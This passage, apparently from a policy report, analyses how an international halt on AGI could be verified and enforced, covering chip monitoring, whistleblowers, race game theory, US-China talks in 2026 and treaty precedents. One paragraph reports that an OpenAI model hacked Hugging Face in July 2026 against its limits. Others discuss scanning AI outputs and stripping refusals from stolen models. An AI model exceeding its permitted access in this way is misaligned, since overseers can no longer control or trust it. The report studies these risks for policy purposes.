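| Secure hardware on or beside the chip | Where the chip is and what it is running | Months for weak versions, two to five years for strong ones |
| Automated review of code and training | Whether a developer is using forbidden methods | Similar tools exist, but none that rivals could rely on |
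| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether a hidden project exists | Ready now |

The International Atomic Energy Agency has long used the simplest methods, cameras and seals, to monitor nuclear sites. It runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place. Limiting data flow between chips is also fairly simple in principle. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions exchange little. A slow connection between groups of chips therefore allows ordinary use but makes a large training run inefficient.

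Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they studied would need years of research before anyone could use them, but they argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. If inspectors could not tell what a data centre was doing, the MIRI draft would require its owner to switch off the chips until they could. A halt could therefore begin with today's tools, but it would be more expensive and more intrusive than one that waited for better hardware.

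The draft provides challenge inspections for undeclared sites. A government that suspects a secret project can ask the Executive Council to approve a visit, and if the Council approves, the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would face at most twenty such visits a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a similar right, but no member has ever used it, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. The United States and China could each veto a visit to their own sites (see Section 1).

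### People who might talk

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 ways to police a research ban, of which whistleblowers and intelligence gathering appear the most useful against secret projects. Social norms help inspectors most here, because someone inside a project is more likely to report it if she thinks the work is wrong, whereas a satellite works equally well whatever people think of AGI.

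Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 200 such people, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. If stigma raises each person's chance to 1%, the chance of at least one report rises to 87%. With 20 people, the same change raises it from 2% to 18%. Stigma therefore makes a large project much riskier to run and gives builders a strong reason to keep projects small.

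Besides researchers, Scher and colleagues mention data-centre operators, hardware sellers and cooling technicians among the people who would know about a secret project. People who turned down a job on it would know too. To hire fifty experts, a builder must approach 100 if half of them accept, but 500 if only one in ten does. In the second case, 450 people outside the project have some idea that it exists. Police could add to the risk of discovery by posing as willing experts or chip sellers.

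Under the MIRI draft, governments would have to protect informants from dismissal, prosecution and violence, and offer them and their families asylum. Confidentiality agreements would not bind anyone reporting a violation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also suggests rewarding informants. The SEC, the American financial regulator, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher and colleagues worry that governments would see payments as bribing their citizens to betray them, which is a reasonable concern when the violator is a state.

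Inspectors could also interview researchers without waiting for someone to come forward. They would start with people who used to do the forbidden work or now do similar work, and an official from the researcher's own country could sit in to prevent abuse. Lie detectors would add little at present, because scientists have not shown that the tests screen people reliably. Governments could monitor where former frontier researchers work. If several left good jobs at about the same time and gave vague accounts of what they did next, that would justify a closer look.

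AI may make such sources more valuable. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will flood intelligence services with false information and may make electronic communications less secure, so the services will depend more on human sources.

The calculation above is too optimistic because it treats each person's decision as independent. People in a secret project watch one another, and the builder chooses them partly for loyalty. About sixty outsiders knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing, and nobody stopped him. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands and ran for years before a senior scientist defected. A clear duty to report and a safe place to go would probably have helped in He's case, but the Soviet state could punish an informant's family before any treaty body could protect them.

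### How long could a project stay hidden?

If inspectors have a 30% chance of finding a project each year, its chance of staying hidden for five years is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The chance of finishing undetected depends heavily on the yearly detection rate and on how long the builder needs.

| Yearly chance of detection | Hidden for 2 years | Hidden for 5 years | Hidden for 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
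| 10% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 30% | 49% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |

These rates are assumptions, because there has never been a treaty against AGI and so there is no record of projects caught and missed. Inspectors are also unlikely to do equally well every year. Their best chance would come at the start, when they count the existing chips and compare the total with sales records. If they had a 60% chance of finding the project in the first year and 10% in each later year, it would have a 26% chance of going undetected for five years.

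The table shows why a project's speed matters as much as its secrecy. If the AI Futures Project is right that a hidden project would need more than a decade, even mediocre inspectors would probably catch it. If the project needed only two years, inspectors would need a 78% chance of finding it each year to cut its chance of staying hidden to 5%.

A private group in a country that enforced the treaty would be the least likely to succeed before it was found, because it would have to buy chips on a watched market while the local police looked for it. A government could use chips it already owned, house them on a military base and employ people with security clearances. The chance of detection might be well above 30% for the private group and well below that for the government, so the secret projects most likely to last are also the best funded. Finding a project in time would achieve little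 unless someone then stopped it (Section 8 covers sanctions and force).

### How long does a cap on compute last?

Building AGI takes less time and fewer chips as methods improve. Suppose a treaty begins when the compute needed for AGI is a hundred times what a hidden project could obtain. If better methods cut the need to a third each year, that margin disappears in about 4.2 years. If they cut it to two-thirds each year, the margin lasts about 11.4 years.

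The threefold rate estimated in Section 1 may be too high for a small secret project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites later work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that several of the most important improvements have different effects in small and large training runs. The rate may be too low in a year with a breakthrough. Another sevenfold advance like the transformer would shorten the 4.2 years to 2.4.

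This is the main reason for restricting research as well as chips. The threefold rate comes from a period when thousands of people worked openly and learned from one another. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* guesses that criminal penalties and stigma together would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, 10% of the effort would reduce the compute needed by only about 10% a year, and the hundredfold margin would last 42 years. Progress would probably slow less than that, since the remaining researchers could try the most promising ideas first. But even if it slowed only to the 1.5-fold rate, the halt would gain about seven years.

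Stigma might therefore help more by slowing progress on methods than by stopping any particular project. Most useful ideas come from people who want to publish and don't intend to build AGI in secret. If they work on something else, a hidden project has fewer ideas to borrow. The AI Futures Project wants to let AI advance by adding monitored chips while tightly limiting research on better algorithms, because algorithms, unlike chips, can leak to a hidden project.

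The research ban is also the hardest part to check. A study by MIRI's Peter Barnett found that about half of the algorithmic improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could reliably find every set of chips that small, and Scher, in his talk, calls verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so to test them properly a secret project would later need a larger cluster, which inspectors have a better chance of finding.

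Inspectors could also look for the results of forbidden research. They could review the code for every sizeable training run at a declared site and ask where any unfamiliar method came from. This would keep a secret project from using the world's largest data centres to finish its work. Inspectors could test new models for abilities that the declared compute and methods do not explain, although a surprising result would only be a reason to investigate.

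### When AI does the research

The discussion of informants so far assumes that people do most of the work, which is becoming less true. Frontier companies are trying to automate their own engineers' and researchers' jobs, although people still matter in the process. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* predicts that the balance between human and AI work will shift substantially within several years. By the time a treaty took effect, AI systems would probably be doing a large share of AI research, and perhaps all of it.

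Automation could use up the safety margin faster. If help from AI doubled the speed at which methods improve, the compute needed would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold, and a hundredfold margin would last about two years.

Automation also weakens social pressure. A project that replaces 180 of its 200 people with AI systems has 180 fewer people who might refuse to join, quit in protest or call an inspector. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting the project each year, as in the earlier example, the yearly chance of a report falls from 87% to 18%. The builder would also hear fewer objections from colleagues he respects. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* predicts that once AI can do the research without human experts, a secret project will need only computing power.

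Automated AI researchers make the control of chips more important, because they run on chips and need more chips to test their ideas. A hidden project with a thousand of them and few chips would spend most of its time waiting for results if progress is limited by experiments, but it could get a long way if progress is limited by good ideas. Studies of automated research have reached different conclusions about which is true, and companies have not published enough to settle it. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one, so a site too small to train a frontier model might still be large enough to run one as a researcher.

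Developers could try to make AI systems refuse to help with a secret project. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing them to follow agreed principles, including never helping to violate an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for systems like those of 2024, given a few years and a lot of effort, but it might be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. If it worked, AI systems would refuse to help, as stigma is supposed to make people refuse. They would do so more consistently than people because every copy of a model has the same training, though every copy would also share any flaw in that training.

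An OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 even though it was not supposed to, so a model meant to refuse forbidden research might still help with it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* therefore combines refusal with outside checks. Data centres could be limited to running models on an approved list, and separate software could scan requests and answers for forbidden research. AI companies already scan for some dangerous uses, so adding another is fairly easy, but proving to a rival government that the scan covers everything is much harder. Scanning would at least be less objectionable than reading researchers' messages, since few people think an AI system has a right to privacy.

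These safeguards work only on chips that inspectors can see. A government that had stolen a capable model and hidden enough chips could run the model without the scans and try to remove its refusals. Company security probably could not keep a well-resourced state from stealing one, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. Protecting existing models from theft would therefore be as much a part of the halt as counting chips.

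This makes the timing of a treaty more important. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves, so inspectors could focus on preventing new ones from being trained. Once existing models can do much of the research, inspectors will also have to watch what those models are doing, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder. The AI Futures Project assumes in Plan A that the deal begins a year before AI can fully automate coding. A reply defending the plan, in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, says that secret projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after that point.

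## Would governments join, and would they stay?

Governments would have to sign an agreement to halt AGI development, impose it on their own companies, and keep to it even when they suspected a rival of cheating. Their willingness depends heavily on how dangerous they think AGI is, and a simple model shows why.

### What a government gains by cheating

Suppose two states can each build AGI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If either state builds, a disaster occurs with probability p, and both lose C. If there is no disaster, the winner gains W and the other state loses L, perhaps because the winner can dictate terms to it.

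If its rival holds back, a state that builds can expect

(1 − p)W − pC

This is above zero only when p is below W/(W + C), which is 10% if W is 1 and C is 9.

If its rival builds AGI, a state that holds back has an expected value of −(1 − p)L − pC, where p is the chance of disaster, L is the loss from losing the race and C is the harm from a disaster. If building too adds no danger and gives the state an even chance of winning the race, which is worth W, its expected value is (1 − p)(W − L)/2 − pC. The risk of disaster is the same either way, so building is the better choice at any p below 1.

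| Danger (p) | Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Hold back | 0 | −1.40 |
| 5% | Build | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| 20% | Hold back | 0 | −2.60 |
| 20% | Build | −1.00 | −1.80 |

At 5%, each state does better by building, whether or not the other does, although both would be better off if neither built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each state does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so a halt and a race are both stable.

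At 20%, a state should hold back as long as it thinks the chance that its rival is building is below 56%. At 11%, a chance of just over 10% is enough to make it build. Inspections therefore matter most when governments think the danger only slightly outweighs the prize.

Joining a race may also add danger, because both sides hurry. In the 20% case, joining is no longer worthwhile if it would raise the danger above about 29%. A government that believed the danger would rise that far would hold back even while its rival built, but it would have to be very sure of its estimate.

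Whether an agreement holds depends on the less worried government. If one government puts the danger from AGI at 20% and the other at 5%, the second is tempted to cheat, and the first has good reason to expect cheating. Penalties can help offset the temptation. For the government that puts the danger at 5%, the gain from cheating is 0.50. If inspectors had an even chance of stopping the project in time, a penalty of 0.50 for getting caught would cancel that gain.

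The choice of C matters a lot. If a disaster is 99 times as bad as losing the race, the line falls from 10% to 1%. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations would put it lower still, while a president facing an election might put it higher. The model also treats each state as a single person, but real governments answer to voters, generals and companies that want to keep building.

### The case for racing, and against it

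In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also arrive at a stag hunt, but by a different argument. They start with payoffs that reflect the case for racing and revise them in three steps. Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size.

| Payoff to one state | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
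| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Supporters of racing to build AGI assume that it is feasible soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who controls it, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. Many Americans who share these assumptions fear that China would use AGI to entrench authoritarian rule worldwide. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended trying to reach AGI first through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Supporters also argue that racing would bring AGI's great benefits sooner, and that safety researchers need powerful models to study.

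Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that even the winner of a race would face separate dangers. It might lose control of its AGI, or a rival that expected to lose might attack it before it won. AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence by helping one side find the other's submarines and missiles. Safety research would help less in a race, because developers who learned that a model was dangerous would feel unable to stop.

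They also doubt that a small lead would bring domination, which might take a lead of many steps. A rival could close the gap by stealing the leader's model or sabotaging its data centres. The risk of theft weakens the case for racing, but it also makes a halt harder to keep, because a thief would start with everything the leader had learned.

The third step, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, is the least secure. It assumes that states can cooperate and that cooperation brings gains of its own, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about that assumption. Without this step, racing alone is worth exactly as much as mutual restraint, so a government would have no firm reason to keep its word. The second step could have gone further, however, because a state that races alone can also lose control of its AGI. In the two-state model, that risk is enough to make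 restraint stable.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between countries. They cited Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had found no public evidence that China was racing. They therefore warned that if the United States chose to race, it could create the rival it was trying to beat. That warning is harder to act on once leaders talk openly of winning, and by September 2026 President Trump had said that beating China was the main thing that mattered in AI (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

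If the United States is well ahead when a halt begins, it has more time to respond if China cheats. But China would see that lead as a reason to refuse, since it would have to stop while behind. Amodei's proposal for international coordination has the same problem. He also holds that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, so China would have to accept second place for as long as the arrangement lasted.

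### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December. After their September summit in Washington, they announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's name for AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions of the text, and the Chinese one kept the ordinary term for AI.

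Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American preparations, said the US and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. One purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Neither the US nor China has explained publicly what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If a false rumour of a secret project can start a race, the channel could still make one a little less likely by letting governments ask about the rumour quickly. But a government that was cheating would deny it.

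American and Chinese officials discussed AI shortly before the September summit, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls candid and constructive. Both governments said in September that the next round of talks would take place by the end of November. It is unclear whether it did. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither Bessent's remarks afterwards nor the official Chinese report mentions a separate session of the dialogue.

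In Shenzhen, Xi called for China and the United States to coordinate against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

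The most definite result concerned military use of AI. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This limits how armies use AI but leaves both countries free to build it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a wider agreement on safety, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific mechanism.

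Three days before the meeting, the American government had tightened its restrictions on AI chips again, including on chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He thought China was probably many years behind in making its own chips.

These choices fit a government that thinks the danger is below the level that would justify a halt, or that its rival will build AGI whatever happens. China's position is harder to read. Xi has asked for shared rules and technical standards, which a worried government would want, but so would one that was behind and hoped to slow the leader down. A halt might give China access to chips it cannot buy now, since the MIRI draft lets members sell them to one another for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the loss of the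 American lead as a drawback of their plan.

Scher and colleagues suggest approaching a halt in stages, beginning with transparency and measures to build confidence. An incident channel and an exchange of testing methods would fit the first stage. Later stages require governments to make concessions, and neither government had agreed to any by early December.

### Parliaments and the United Nations

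Legislators have gone further toward a halt than presidents. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence would cover most of the leading companies if it passed, and a British ban would cover Google DeepMind's headquarters in London. But in the two-state model, a country that stops alone gets the worst result. A legislator who expects China to continue therefore has a reason to vote no, even if she thinks AGI is very dangerous.

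A country could pass a ban that takes effect only when other countries pass similar laws. This would let its legislature commit to stopping without stopping alone, and it would show other governments that the country was serious. But it would also give each country an excuse to wait, as the AI companies did in September.

The world leaders who called for pacing at the United Nations that month asked for less than a halt, and General Assembly speeches are not binding. The Security Council can impose binding sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto them, as can Russia, Britain and France. Other governments can embarrass the United States and China for refusing a treaty, but they cannot force them to sign one.

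### Do treaties change what governments do?

Governments often sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway, so high compliance may not show that a treaty worked. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) reviewed 224 studies that tried to measure treaties' real effects and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones.

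Treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. Enforcement was the only design feature that showed potential to make the less successful treaties more effective. The treaties that worked seemed to do so by changing norms and expectations rather than through slower legal processes.

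This gives some support to the view that treaties change behaviour through norms. It also suggests that governments should not rely on a norm alone when a treaty has no means of enforcement. A halt on AGI would be a security treaty, one of the types with a poor record.

That record may be a little too pessimistic a guide. When a government breaks a human rights treaty, it mostly harms its own citizens, so other governments have little reason to punish it. If governments believed that AGI could kill everyone, each would have a strong reason to punish a violation anywhere. Members could also enforce a halt partly through trade, by refusing to sell chips to countries that stayed out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that did not join, and eventually every country joined. But industry had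 found substitutes for those chemicals, and specialised AI would be a much less complete substitute for AGI.

Finke considers a case in which members cannot switch off one another's data centres. The main reason to comply is then that cheating would damage a country's reputation. This is social pressure among governments, and it works best on a country that needs to keep trading with the others. A government that expected AGI to make it rich and unbeatable might think it would no longer need the others' goodwill.

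### Nuclear weapons

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald makes the best-known argument that a norm can restrain a great power. Fear of retaliation partly explains why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945, but the country also held back against enemies that had none, including North Vietnam and Iraq. She argues that using the weapons had become almost unthinkable.

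In 1953, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state agreed that the taboo on using nuclear weapons would somehow have to be destroyed so that the United States could use its arsenal. They did not succeed, so the taboo restrained even officials who disliked it. Supporters of an AGI treaty hope a norm against building AGI would do the same.

Other evidence suggests that the nuclear taboo is weaker among the public. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017) asked Americans about a hypothetical war with Iran. A clear majority would have approved of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. Leaders may feel more restraint than voters, but the survey makes it doubtful that public horror alone would hold leaders back in a desperate war.

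The taboo also covers only the use of nuclear weapons, not their possession. By the mid-1980s, nobody had used one in war for forty years, but the world had about 70,000 warheads. A halt on AGI would have to stop governments from building it, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer comparison. That treaty let five countries keep their weapons and probably persuaded many others not to acquire any. North Korea joined, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb in 2006.

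Fear helped produce the nuclear agreements. Finke notes that President Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. Finke thinks such strong beliefs explain why governments accepted inspections they would otherwise have found costly and intrusive. By 1962 governments had also seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Nobody has seen AGI kill anyone, and supporters of a halt want governments to act before that happens.

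### The landmine ban

The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines relies on stigma more than most arms treaties do. It has no standing inspectorate, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. Even so, its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in them has almost ended. Even outside the treaty, the United States has used hardly any anti-personnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991.

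Russia's invasion of Ukraine strained the norm. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. Their governments argued that Russia was a threat and had never given up mines. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, although under the treaty's terms a withdrawal cannot take effect while a country is at war.

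Norway also borders Russia, and it stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister warned that leaving would weaken the stigma against mines and make it easier for others to use them again. Fear of a neighbour outweighed the norm for five democracies that had kept the treaty for years, but Norway's choice shows that fear did not decide the matter by itself.

This matches the two-state model. The norm held while its members felt safe, but failed in the countries that most expected to face an enemy with mines. The ban survives these departures because laying mines in Finland does not put them back in Cambodia. A halt on AGI could not survive the same departures if even one of the five countries then built AGI.

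### What happens to a state that refuses

The MIRI draft relies first on incentives to join. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and they would deny non-members AI chips and the equipment to make them. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other state, because few could risk falling out with both.

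If a country kept working towards superintelligence, members would normally begin with trade sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If these failed or there was no time to try them, Article XII would allow cyberattacks, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on data centres. A member could act on "credible evidence" that a project was under way or imminent. It would have to name its target publicly as soon as security allowed, state what would end the attack, and stop once the threat had ended. It could not use the attack to take territory or replace a government.

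Other members would promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council would review each attack afterwards, but because it acts by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. These limits would constrain small members more than the two countries most able to launch an attack.

The draft bases all this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that training a model is one. Members could agree among themselves to treat it as one, but a country that had refused to join would not have agreed to that.

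Scher and colleagues cite several precedents. The Stuxnet cyberattack, reportedly by the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that powerful countries will use force to stop a weapons programme, but each target was far weaker than its attackers and had no nuclear weapons. Nobody has bombed a nuclear power's laboratories to enforce a treaty, and an attempt by the United States or China to bomb the other's could start a nuclear war.

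### The danger of war

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that the threat of sabotage could prevent a race to superintelligence even without a treaty. Under what they called mutual assured AI malfunction, each great power would hold back because it knew its rivals would sabotage its project.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify several ways this could go wrong. Companies and governments will improve their security, perhaps with AI's help, until hacking and covert sabotage no longer work and only the threat of missiles remains. An intelligence mistake could lead a government to fire at an ordinary data centre. And a government that does not believe AGI is dangerous may not believe that others would risk a war to stop it, so it may not take their threats seriously until they fire.

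A treaty would reduce some of these dangers. It would define in advance what counted as a violation, and inspectors could visit a suspect site before anyone attacked it, which would give governments less reason to act on a rumour. Inspections would help least with a country that had refused both the treaty and its inspectors.

War could also break out without a treaty, because a country that thought its rival was about to gain permanent domination might attack to prevent it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not determine whether a race or a system of threats carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation. The answer probably depends on who is outside the agreement. If the United States and China are both members, threats of force would mostly be aimed at weaker countries, and sanctions might be enough. If either stays out, enforcement against it is hardly credible.

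### Who would hold the power?

Critics object that a halt would need a great deal of surveillance and that only a few parties would control it. Besides the chip registers and interviews described in Section 7, the MIRI draft would place American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations in other countries. The treaty's technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both governments. A French or Indian company could have to explain its research to two foreign powers, while its own government would have no vote on the Council unless the first two members admitted it.

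Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse. Whoever controlled a working superintelligence, they say, might have more power than any government has ever had, and those in control could be fewer than ten people in a private company. They suggest keeping the authorities' powers narrow, sharing control among several countries and publishing what the authorities do.

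The reply is persuasive if superintelligence is close and someone could control it. A person who thinks it is decades away would have to accept surveillance now to prevent a dictatorship that may never come. The reply also leaves out alternatives to the treaty other than an unregulated race. Slowing development through national laws would concentrate less power in the treaty's two leading governments than the treaty would, but companies could still eventually build superintelligence.

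The objection affects whether countries would join, as well as whether they should. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also gave some countries privileges it denied to others, which is partly why India refused to sign it. A halt would be somewhat fairer, since it would also forbid the United States and China to train larger models. But both countries would begin the halt with the best existing models and most of the chips.

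Social pressure could also weaken. A researcher in Bangalore or Paris might accept that AGI is dangerous and still see the treaty as a way for two powers to protect their position. If her colleagues agreed with her, breaking the rules could earn her respect. More seats on the Council would make the treaty look more legitimate, but each new member with a veto would make quick decisions harder.

### Leaving early

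Governments rarely sign arms treaties they can never leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and the United States used a similar clause to leave a treaty on missile defence in 2002. The right to withdraw makes governments more willing to join, but it also gives each member a reason to prepare for others to leave.

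Finke recommends that members give four months' notice before withdrawing from an AI agreement. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match the members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. In a sample of 86 international agreements, a little over a quarter had notice periods of four months or less.

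If a member left in order to race, the others would have the same four months as warning. Under the MIRI draft, the departing member would still have its chips and data centres, so it might need to build very little. A longer notice period would give the others more time to negotiate or impose sanctions, but a government determined to race might then ignore the notice requirement and leave at once.

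### When would a halt end?

Finke looked at major treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none with criteria for deciding when its purpose was complete and it could end. They mostly contain rules for individual members that want to leave before then. A treaty on AGI would need such criteria, because most of its supporters want AI development to resume when it is safe.

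A good condition for resuming development would track the real danger, be easy to check, leave governments some freedom and have worked before. Finke ranks tracking the danger first, but conditions that track it more closely are usually harder to check. He also expects companies to work hard to meet the wording of a condition, whether or not they have met its purpose. Opponents of AI might try to keep the halt going after the danger had passed.

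| Condition | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| None; the halt is permanent | Nobody can game it | It could outlast the danger |
| A fixed date | Everyone knows when it has arrived | The danger may remain, and companies can prepare to race |
| Agreement among experts | It can respond to new evidence | Governments may distrust the experts or weigh the risks differently |
| Mathematical proof that a system meets safety requirements | Others can check the proof | It may be impossible for large systems, and the requirements may omit something |

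Scher and colleagues would rely mainly on experts to decide when to lift the halt. They suggest waiting for a research field that has solved safety problems for years, agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single project that the whole world can monitor. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Each added condition makes the halt safer to lift but gives governments something else to disagree about.

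Finke proposes a compromise in which the halt would run for a fixed period while a new organisation worked out the conditions for safe development. Governments could then gradually raise the cap on computing power. This lets them sign before they agree on what safety means, and they may not sign otherwise. The risk is that they still disagree when the period ends, after their companies have spent years preparing for that date.

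Whether a halt is temporary or permanent also affects how much stigma can help sustain it. People find it easier to condemn something that is always wrong than something that will become legal in five years. If a halt had a fixed end, students could train for AGI work and investors could keep teams together until then, without anyone thinking badly of them. A permanent ban would support a stronger stigma, but governments that want AGI's benefits would be less likely to accept one.

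A halt that ended only when experts agreed to lift it would not need a fixed end date. But many of the people qualified to judge would be former AI researchers, and some would get their old careers back if the halt ended. The treaty could bar the experts who decide from working for AI companies for some years afterward, though this would leave fewer experts to choose from.
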